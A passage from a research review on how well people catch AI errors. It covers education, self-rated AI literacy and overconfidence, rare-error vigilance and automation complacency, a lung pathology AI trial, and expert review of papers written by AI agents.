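The emissions experiment comes closer to measuring detection. Workers aged 35 and over missed fewer errors than those aged 18 to 34, but only those aged 35 to 54 were clearly more accurate overall. Men were more accurate than women and rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues did not measure reasoning ability or knowledge of emissions reporting, so differences in either could explain these results. Age made no difference to how well the clinicians who judged photographs of wounds resisted wrong advice.

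### Does schooling help outside the subject?

Few experiments separate general education from subject knowledge, so researchers do not know how much schooling alone helps people catch AI errors. Beck and colleagues did not include education in their statistical models, and Denecke and Gabarron did not ask about it. Mizrak and colleagues compared employees with and without postgraduate education to check that their test worked the same way for both groups. A test can work the same way for two groups with very different average scores, so this check does not show whether education helped.

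The results on reasoning ability don't show whether education predicts who catches errors. People with more schooling tend to do better on reasoning tests, but a person can reason well without a degree, and people may gain knowledge and habits from a degree that reasoning tests don't measure.

In the emissions experiment, workers corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of errors in which the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. Finding these errors mostly requires reading a table carefully, a skill that general education could plausibly improve.

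The workers corrected only 31% of the errors that broke the rules on which emissions to count, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. To recognise that the AI's figure in one table was correct, workers had to know two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% judged it correctly. Someone with a degree in another subject might read the table perfectly and still misjudge the figure.

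Researchers could test this directly by giving people with different amounts of schooling the same AI answers on a subject none of them had studied, and measuring their reasoning ability and relevant knowledge separately. If the more educated people still had a higher d′ after the researchers controlled for both, better checking habits would be a likely explanation. If they were only more confident, education would have given them no advantage in catching errors.

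Surveys cannot replace such a test. Graduates may report verifying AI answers more often than other people do because they are more aware that they should, because they use AI for work that requires checking, or because they remember the few times they checked but not the many times they didn't. Even an accurate report of how often people check doesn't show whether they catch errors. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who opened more web pages were no more accurate.

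People's descriptions of their own abilities also predict accuracy weakly. Among the Turkish employees, confidence in using AI correlated only 0.16 with accuracy on the 24 decisions, compared with 0.46 for the reasoning test.

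## Do frequent and AI-literate users overestimate their ability to spot errors?

People who use AI every day read far more of its answers than other people do, but this may not make them good at spotting its errors. Practice improves a skill mainly when people find out how well they did, and a user who misses an AI error usually gets no sign of having missed it.

Suppose a user reads 1,000 chatbot answers in a year, 100 of which are wrong, and notices 20 of the errors. The user has detected 20% of the errors, but because they don't know about the other 80, the chatbot's error rate looks like 2% to them. They may therefore believe they catch almost every error.

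Some missed errors are discovered later, when a program crashes or a colleague objects. The table shows how the user's apparent record changes with the share of the 80 missed errors that are later discovered.

| Missed errors that surface | Errors the user knows about | Apparent detection rate | Apparent error rate of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100% | 2% |
| 5% | 24 | 83% | 2.4% |
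| 25% | 40 | 50% | 4% |
| All | 100 | 20% | 10% |

Even if a quarter of the missed errors surfaced, the user would think they caught half of all errors when they caught a fifth.

A more careful user who noticed 60 of the same 100 errors would put the chatbot's error rate at 6% and might trust it less. People who are bad at spotting errors therefore have more reason to stop checking. False alarms can add to users' overconfidence, because a user who rejects a correct answer without looking it up will remember it as an error they caught.

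### The errors that users notice

The errors people remember tend to be obvious ones. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used them, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Among those who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. Some of the 18% may therefore have seen well-written hallucinations without noticing. One of the unsure participants acknowledged this possibility: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

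The survey included an example of a hallucination, which unsettled some participants who had not known that AI could hallucinate. One wrote that every answer AI had given them now made them feel insecure. Another had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts and wondered whether to stop using it. Someone who reads a summary instead of the original can't notice errors in the summary, however many summaries they read.

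The errors that computer engineering students reported to Shoufan and Esmaeil were mostly made-up citations and information. The researchers think this reflects which errors students can detect, not which are most common, because recognising flawed reasoning takes subject knowledge.

Using AI does not seem to make people expect more errors, either. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. After adjustment for attitudes and familiarity, AI users were about as likely as non-users to say that AI often makes mistakes. But the odds of saying so were 2.6 times as high among people who called themselves very familiar with AI as among people who were unfamiliar with it. Researchers therefore can't treat use and familiarity as interchangeable.

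Experience led some respondents to check more and others to check less. Some began checking after AI gave them references that did not exist. Others checked at first but stopped because the answers seemed reliable. They may have been right, but a user who missed most of the chatbot's errors would have reached the same conclusion. Some respondents saw no need to check because they believed AI had access to the entire internet.

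Surveys give different estimates of how many people check AI output, partly because their questions differ. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, about 75% of the 890 people who gave a relevant answer said they checked it at least sometimes. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. Even people who check may check the wrong answers. In the American survey, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they knew, as did many of the statistics learners.

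### Physicians who saw the outcomes

People can fail to learn that an AI is wrong even when they get immediate feedback. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

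The AI's labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

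| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients given it | 89% | 56% | – |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients given it | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians rated the drug as more effective for patients labeled "highly sensitive", although the outcomes did not support a difference. Physicians in the first experiment also rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5.

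The physicians' decisions may have made the labels look right. On average, physicians who had the working drug gave it to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 14 of the others would have recovered. This gap came entirely from more of the "highly sensitive" patients having received the drug, but a physician who only noticed that more of them recovered would have seen it as confirmation of the labels. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

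Physicians may have been less wrong about the useless drug than their ratings suggest, because they may have taken "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered. That share was 70%, close to their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients. This misunderstanding would not explain why they gave lower ratings for patients with the other label.

Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The disease was unfamiliar, and the physicians had no reason to think the system was untested. They could learn of the error only by comparing recovery rates over many patients. Simpler feedback seems to work better. It did so in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, where it was combined with payment. Everyday chatbot users seldom get either kind of feedback.

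### Estimated and actual scores with ChatGPT

People who get little feedback on their work with AI may also misjudge how good that work is. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this. The research later appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, but the figures below come from the preprint.

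In the first experiment, 246 people in the United States solved 20 multiple-choice reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test using ChatGPT-4o, which they had to prompt at least once per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. On average, they overestimated their scores by about 3.5 points, estimating 16.50 correct answers when they had 12.98. They scored about three points higher than people who had solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study.

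The second experiment, with 452 people, included its own group without AI, and everyone could earn a bonus for an accurate estimate. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the average scores.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Actual wrong answers | 6.69 | 10.29 |
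| Wrong answers implied by the estimate | 2.87 | 6.38 |

People who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by almost the same number of points as people who did not, so ChatGPT did not increase the overestimate. The first experiment had suggested that it might, but its comparison group came from a different study.

People with ChatGPT had 3.6 fewer wrong answers than people without it, and believed they had 3.5 fewer. The number of errors they did not suspect was therefore about the same in both groups, just under four, but these errors made up 57% of all wrong answers with ChatGPT and 38% without it. If users rechecked only as many answers as they thought were wrong, those with ChatGPT would leave a larger share of their errors unchecked.

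Unlike these totals, the confidence ratings show whether people knew which of their answers were wrong. People in both groups, with ChatGPT and without AI, had only a faint sense of this. Average confidence with ChatGPT was 86 out of 100 for correct answers and 83 for incorrect ones, compared with 78 and 73 without AI. The ratings also measure metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their own correct answers from their incorrect ones. For a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same person, that person would typically have been more confident in the correct one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

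### Did the Dunning-Kruger effect disappear?

Fernandes and colleagues also report that AI use removed the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with low scores to overestimate themselves the most. They based this on a statistical model with two equations:

Expected share of correct answers = Φ(skill)

Expected share a person believes are correct = Φ((skill + bias) ÷ noise)

The function Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a proportion, reversing the function z used to calculate d′. A positive bias raises everyone's estimate. Noise above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle of the scale, which raises low scorers' estimates and lowers high scorers'. In the model, the Dunning-Kruger effect requires both a positive bias and noise above 1.

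For the second experiment, the model's central estimates were a bias of 0.63 and noise of 1.13 with ChatGPT, and a bias of 0.75 and noise of 1.53 without it. The table shows the self-estimates these values imply.

| Actual score out of 20 | Implied self-estimate with ChatGPT | Implied self-estimate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.7 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| 16 | 18.1 | 17.0 |

In both columns, the lowest-scoring quarter of participants overestimated themselves by more than the highest-scoring quarter, though the difference was smaller with ChatGPT. The researchers say the effect disappeared with ChatGPT, because noise could not be distinguished from 1, so a general bias could account for the remaining pattern. Since a difference remained, it would be safer to say that the effect became weaker.

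### Self-rated AI literacy and overestimation

The evidence about AI-literate users comes from a 31-item questionnaire in which the people who had used ChatGPT rated their technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. The table shows how each rating correlated with overestimation and metacognitive sensitivity. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

| Self-rated scale | Overestimation, experiment 1 | Overestimation, experiment 2 | Sensitivity, experiment 1 | Sensitivity, experiment 2 |
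|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21* | 0.20* | −0.10 | −0.21* |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10 | 0.14* | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Practical application | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.15* |

People who rated their technical understanding more highly expected to score higher but did not. The effect is small. In the first experiment, a person whose rating was one standard deviation higher overestimated their score by about 0.8 more questions out of 20. Of two randomly chosen participants, the one with the higher rating would overestimate more about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

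The results on sensitivity matter more for catching errors, because a person who feels equally sure of right and wrong answers doesn't know which ones to recheck. In the second experiment, people who rated their technical understanding highly had somewhat more trouble judging which answers were likely to be wrong, as measured by their confidence. The first experiment found no reliable link, so the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

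Self-ratings of AI literacy also reflect confidence, as Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge, and this may explain part of the correlation with overestimation. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the problems, so those who thought they had done well with ChatGPT may have rated their AI skills more highly.

A test of AI knowledge would show whether people who actually understand AI overestimate themselves. Giving the questionnaire to the group without AI would also have helped. If people who call themselves AI-literate overestimate their scores just as much when they work without it, the result reflects their general view of themselves and has little to do with how they use AI.

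### From AI literacy to frequent use

News coverage misreported this finding about self-rated AI literacy as one about frequent use. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* says in its headline that heavier users are more likely to overestimate their abilities, and the article adds that the most experienced users do so the most. The experiments do not support either statement, because the researchers did not analyse how often participants used AI. Aalto University's announcement, republished as HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, more accurately refers to users who considered themselves more AI literate.

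Frequent users may still overestimate their ability to spot errors, but a correlation would not show that frequent use causes overestimation. People who miss a chatbot's errors have fewer reasons to stop using it, so poor detection could lead to heavy use.

The experiments did not measure error detection directly either. Participants estimated how many of their final answers were right, not how many of ChatGPT's mistakes they had caught. A final answer could be wrong because the participant had accepted ChatGPT's mistake or rejected its correct answer.

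ChatGPT alone averaged about 13.7 out of 20, slightly more than the 13.3 scored by the people who used it in the second experiment. These users seem to have introduced at least as many mistakes as they corrected. Fernandes and colleagues note that 59% of them scored higher than ChatGPT, but 14 correct answers were enough to do that.

According to HIIT, most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per problem and accepted the result without checking it. However, the logs from the first experiment contain 11,944 prompts for 4,920 attempts at a problem, or about 2.4 prompts per attempt. A minority may have sent many prompts, or participants may have pasted a problem and its answer options separately.

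Horowitz and Kahn's curve does not test whether frequent and AI-literate users overestimate their ability to spot errors either, because it does not show how good people thought their own judgement was.

### Missing steps in an AI's plan

To test whether frequent users overestimate their ability to spot AI errors, researchers would have to measure how often people use AI, how many of its errors they think they catch, and how many they actually catch. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured something close to each in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. They asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Participants could request a plan written by ChatGPT, from which the researchers had secretly removed a key step.

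The missing step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who had requested the AI's help and in 30% of the plans by people who had declined it. In a second experiment, with 300 people, the researchers removed three steps and randomly chose who would see the AI's plan. People who saw it included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people who did not see it.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the second result is good evidence that an incomplete plan can stop people from thinking of steps they would otherwise have included. But most people left the steps out even without AI, so only part of the low figure reflects a failure to check the AI's work. A missing step is also harder to notice than a false statement.

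Two thirds of the people in the first experiment had used generative AI before. Those who used it more often stayed closer to the AI's wording, but the correlation was weak (0.16). Colombatto and colleagues did not compare frequency of use with how often people supplied the missing step. Frequent users may have missed more steps because they copied more, but they may also have been better at recognising when the plan was good enough to copy.

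The researchers also asked people how confident they were in planning each event, which is a different question from how many of the AI's errors they had caught. They conclude that seeing the AI's plan raised people's self-confidence, but the evidence is weak because the plan made no difference for people who started with average confidence. It seems to have raised confidence among those who began unsure and lowered it among those who began sure. In their film quiz, Marcoccia and colleagues found a much clearer rise in confidence.

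In the second planning experiment, people who felt more confident beforehand did include more of the missing steps, whether or not they saw the AI's plan.

A more direct study could log people's AI use for a month and then give them answers with planted errors. Before hearing the results, participants would estimate what share of the errors they had found. If frequent users overestimated their detection rates by more than other people did, the headline would be right about error detection. The researchers would also need to measure subject knowledge, since people may use AI most in the fields they know best.

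### Frequent users and AI-written text

Frequent AI use can make people very good at recognising AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether a human or an AI had written each article and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each person read 60 articles in the first round, half of them written by GPT-4o. The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates.

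| | Four people who did not use AI for writing | Five people who often used AI for writing |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles recognised | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles mistaken for AI | 52% | 3% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Average confidence | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Here the people without the relevant experience overestimated themselves. They did little better than guessing but felt almost as confident as the frequent users. Across 300 articles in five rounds, a majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong only once.

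Only nine people took part, and the frequent users were not a random sample. Russell and colleagues began with five people, one of whom used AI daily to edit AI-written text and judged almost every article correctly. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who also did well. Five such results are unlikely to be luck, but they don't show how well an average daily user would do.

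Recognising AI-written text is easier to learn than spotting AI errors because the signs are in the text itself. The frequent users looked for words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. People who edit a chatbot's writing know that AI wrote it, so each text gives them another example of AI style. But they aren't told which answers are wrong, and a sentence with a false date uses the same vocabulary as one with the true date. Someone could correctly identify an article as AI-written and still believe a false statement in it.

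Even this skill could fail without the person knowing. One of the five frequent users recognised at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds. The same person recognised 17% in the fourth round, which used the newer model o1-Pro, and none in the fifth, where o1-Pro had instructions to make its writing seem more human. This person had relied too heavily on informal writing as a sign of a human author. The researchers gave no feedback between rounds, so the person could not learn that the method had stopped working.

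### Overconfidence can also lead people to reject AI

People who overestimate their own ability may rely on AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes *Knowing About Knowing*, an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people. In that experiment, participants who overestimated their competence tended to dismiss AI recommendations they should have accepted.

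The law school problems show how this could happen. People without AI solved 9.7 of the 20 problems on average but believed they had solved 13.6, almost exactly the number that ChatGPT solves alone. Someone who believed they did as well as ChatGPT would see little reason to consult it, though copying its answers would have raised their score by about four points on average.

People who overrate what they can do alone are more likely to reject good advice. They may also overrate the work they produce with AI, which makes them less likely to look for its mistakes. For example, a lawyer may reject an AI's correct reading of a contract because they trust their own, then send out an AI-written letter unchecked because it reads well.

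Koch suggests that people judge themselves partly by the quality of their work, which AI can improve much faster than it improves their understanding. One experiment in the review, with 301 participants, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This finding is about confidence in the AI, so it supports only part of Koch's explanation.

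Self-confidence can also make people more willing to question AI. Koch describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported evaluating AI output more actively. Because the workers described their own behaviour, the survey does not show whether the confident ones caught more errors.

In the event-planning experiment, people who were confident in their own planning asked for the AI's help less often. Those who declined it were twice as likely to include the step missing from the AI's plan, but their plans covered only 27% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 55% for people who had asked for help.

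## What happens as AI errors become rarer and harder to see?

Most experiments on catching AI errors used systems that were wrong far more often than a good AI system is. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw wrong suggestions on 30% of the test images, and the schoolchildren in Hatfield heard a wrong or partly wrong answer half the time. When a system makes fewer errors, people have less reason to look for them. The errors that remain may also take more specialised knowledge to see, because the obvious ones are gone.

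### People miss more of what they rarely find

Psychologists have studied rare targets mainly by asking people to search for them in pictures. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the founding experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people were much more likely to miss a target when it rarely appeared. Later experiments confirmed this prevalence effect. Making targets rarer can by itself raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30 or 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

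The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an even larger gap among players of a baggage-search game, who spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different, so some of the rare ones may also have been harder to recognise.

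Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to measure how people judge rare targets. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The largest shifts tended to come from small studies, so the average may be exaggerated. Expertise did not detectably change the size of the effect.

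Raising the threshold for flagging an answer is partly a sensible response to rarer errors. Suppose a reader with a d′ of 1.5 catches 60% of an AI's errors and wrongly flags about 11% of its correct answers. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, the reader catches 12 errors and wrongly flags eight or nine correct answers. If only two are wrong, the reader catches about one error and wrongly flags about ten correct answers at the same threshold. Most people would start flagging less. If they raised their threshold until they caught only 25% of errors, they would wrongly flag between one and two correct answers per 100 answers.

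People also miss rare targets for less sensible reasons. They respond faster when targets are rare, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses disappeared when people could correct a hasty response. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of the pictures contained a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

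Searching a picture differs from checking a chatbot's answer, though in both tasks the material stays in view until the person moves on. An important difference may be feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Chatbot users seldom learn this, so the effect may be weaker for them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even did the opposite and counted more things as targets as targets became rarer. A reader who stops seeing serious AI errors might similarly begin to flag trivial ones.

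### Monitoring a machine that almost never fails

Research on automation comes closer to the situation of someone supervising an AI. In experiments published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people monitor an automated system for failures. When people also had other tasks, after about 20 minutes they caught substantially fewer failures if the system's reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, which is rarely the case for people who use AI at work, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

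*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) tested the extreme case, in which the automation failed just once. In two of the three versions of the task, more people noticed the failure if it came in the first 10 minutes of a half-hour session than if it came in the last 10. In the third version, people did equally well in both periods.

Trust may explain part of the problem. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) asked people to fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Bailey's dissertation reports that people trusted the more reliable systems more, and that their monitoring got worse as their trust rose.

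Making a system less reliable would be a poor solution. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, but they still caught fewer than people who did the work by hand. There were also more failures to catch at lower reliability.

### How many errors get through

Users can miss fewer errors even as their detection rate falls. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

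| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 25% |
| Errors caught | 12 | 0.5 |
| Errors that get through | 8 | 1.5 |

The person checking the newer system is less than half as likely to catch any given error, yet fewer than a fifth as many errors get through. The newer system makes only two errors in the same 100 answers, so more could get through than before only if the person used to catch more than 90% of the older system's 20 errors. An expert who caught 19 of those 20 let one through, and would let more than one through on the newer system, on average, if their detection rate fell below 50%.

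Total harm also depends on how much people use the system and how serious its errors are:

Harm = number of answers × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × average harm per undetected error

With the figures in the table, the newer system does more harm only if the growth in use multiplied by the growth in harm per undetected error comes to more than 5.3. For example, someone who trusts the newer system might ask it three times as many questions and use it for matters where a mistake does twice as much harm. The total harm would then be nine units, compared with eight before. The person would also gain from the extra correct answers, so the newer system could still leave them better off.

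### Fifteen mistakes in a lung pathology trial

A trial with an unusually accurate AI gives one example of these quantities in practice. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with an AI's prediction displayed and once without. Half of the pathologists used the AI first. The questions included whether a tumour was malignant and whether it had started in the lung or spread there from another organ.

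The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses, or 2.3%. The table compares each assisted diagnosis with the same pathologist's unassisted diagnosis of the same case.

| Pathologist's diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right both without and with AI | 4,327 | 22 |
| Wrong without AI, right with it | 473 | 4 |
| Right without AI, wrong with it | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong both without and with AI | 324 | 82 |
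| Total | 5,144 | 120 |

Wrong diagnoses fell from 883 without the AI to 438 with it. Guo and colleagues counted an error as strict harm from the AI only if the pathologist had diagnosed the case correctly alone and then adopted the AI's wrong prediction. That happened in 12 assisted diagnoses, or 0.2%.

The harm was rare mainly because the AI's errors were rare. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 (22%) of the 120 cases where the AI was wrong, and their final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake in 93. The strict definition leaves out 81 of those 93 because the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. That is reasonable for measuring damage done by the AI, but a hospital that relies on pathologists to catch the AI's errors should care about all 93.

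Lack of knowledge seems to explain more of the missed errors than complacency does. In the 120 cases the AI got wrong, the pathologists were right without it in just 34 (28%), compared with 85% of the other cases. With the AI, they were also right in 22 of those 34 cases, a relative self-reliance of 65%. This is the same as for the dermatology physicians, although the pathologists made their two diagnoses weeks apart and some saw the AI's prediction first.

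The trial cannot show whether the rarity of errors made pathologists less likely to catch them, because Guo and colleagues did not vary how often the AI was wrong. The 120 judgments of wrong predictions are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all eight pathologists judged the same 15 cases. Thirteen of those cases were among the third that the pathologists found hardest without AI, which supports the idea that the errors a good system still makes are also hard for people to see.

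All 15 mistakes were also in the third of cases where the AI was least confident, but the pathologists never saw its confidence. Marking those 242 cases would have shown them where to concentrate, and about one in 16 of the marked predictions would have been wrong instead of one in 44. Guo and colleagues divided the cases by confidence only afterwards, so someone would have to test such a marker on new cases.

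The pathologists avoided 26 of the AI's mistakes by disagreeing with it, but they gave a wrong diagnosis in 344 cases where it was right. If they had always accepted the AI's diagnosis, they would have made 120 wrong diagnoses instead of 438. These results don't show that it would be safe to remove the pathologists, because the trial took place at one hospital and an AI's accuracy can drop elsewhere. In a separate test on surgical specimens, the same model was worse at telling tumours that started in the lung from tumours that had spread to it when the slides came from two other hospitals.

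### Small errors and specialised errors

Better systems may also make smaller errors, which are harder to notice. In the test of EduPanel, the AI that scores teaching videos, Dong and colleagues found that people were more likely to detect a planted score the further it was from the AI's original score.

| Size of the planted error on a five-point scale | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
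| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

A small error in a video's score probably does less harm than a large one, so it may matter less if users detect fewer of these errors. In medicine, an error of a few letters can be serious, as with Med-Gemini's "basilar ganglia".

These rates are weak evidence of how well people detect specialised errors, because raters could check every planted error against the video. One video, however, contained a specialised error of its own. Its narrator placed DNA replication in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but replication happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. EduPanel detected the mistake. Although the error was in the video and not in the AI's output, the same experts would presumably have missed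 a false statement about meiosis from an AI.

Non-experts will still be able to catch some of the remaining errors. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems in early 2026 still struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. An attentive person without special training can notice some of these failures, so users' loss of vigilance matters more.

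### Researchers who had already worked on the question

Open-ended research is a harder test, because a paper can contain working code and accurate numbers and still not support its conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

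The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One paper was about how to detect when the data fed to a model had changed in character. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "a huge leap". He also recognised that the paper mostly repeated parts of earlier work. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular.

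Readers could spot some faults without such knowledge. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, and both reviewers found the writing hard to follow. AI reviewers also raised many of the authors' objections, including that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not rule out others. But they gave the most damaging faults too little weight, listing them among many minor ones, and the agents' own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the authors rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. An outside AI reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts.

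Kirgis and colleagues' close knowledge of the problem helped them see which faults were fatal. They did not give the papers to anyone less familiar with the questions, so it is less clear that other specialists would have missed those faults. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A second test on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures, but two questions are too few to show how often agents make such mistakes.

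Ordinary peer review may not be a reliable substitute. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Reviewers who have spent months on the exact question know more, but they are very scarce and could read only a tiny share of what AI agents can produce.

### Which findings should hold for better systems

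Some conclusions from experiments with older AI probably still apply because they concern how people judge an answer. If a reader has no belief about a matter, a wrong answer won't contradict anything they believe, however good the system is. People will probably also still be easier to mislead when a wrong answer comes with evidence that seems to support it. Better systems may make this problem worse, since their mistakes are likely to come with better arguments.

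These detection rates probably do not carry over to rarer, less visible errors. The 15% of errors that statistics learners reported and the 49% of faulty assertions that programmers caught depended on the kinds of errors in those experiments and how often they appeared. Advice about where to look, such as a reminder to check citations, can also go out of date.

It is also uncertain whether experts' advantage will grow or shrink. If the remaining errors take specialised knowledge to detect, experts will catch a larger share of them than other people do. If the errors occur in cases that experts also get wrong, as most did in the lung trial, the gap may narrow because nobody catches them.

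Researchers could separate rarity from difficulty by randomly assigning people to a system that is wrong either 20% or 2% of the time and planting the same errors in both. At 2%, a person who checks 200 answers sees only four errors, which is too few to measure that person's detection rate. Producing 400 chances to catch an error would take 100 such people, reading 20,000 answers in total. The participants would need other work to do at the same time, since the automation experiments suggest that people monitor much better when monitoring is their only task. Half of them could also receive occasional batches with many errors and immediate feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts like these made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards.
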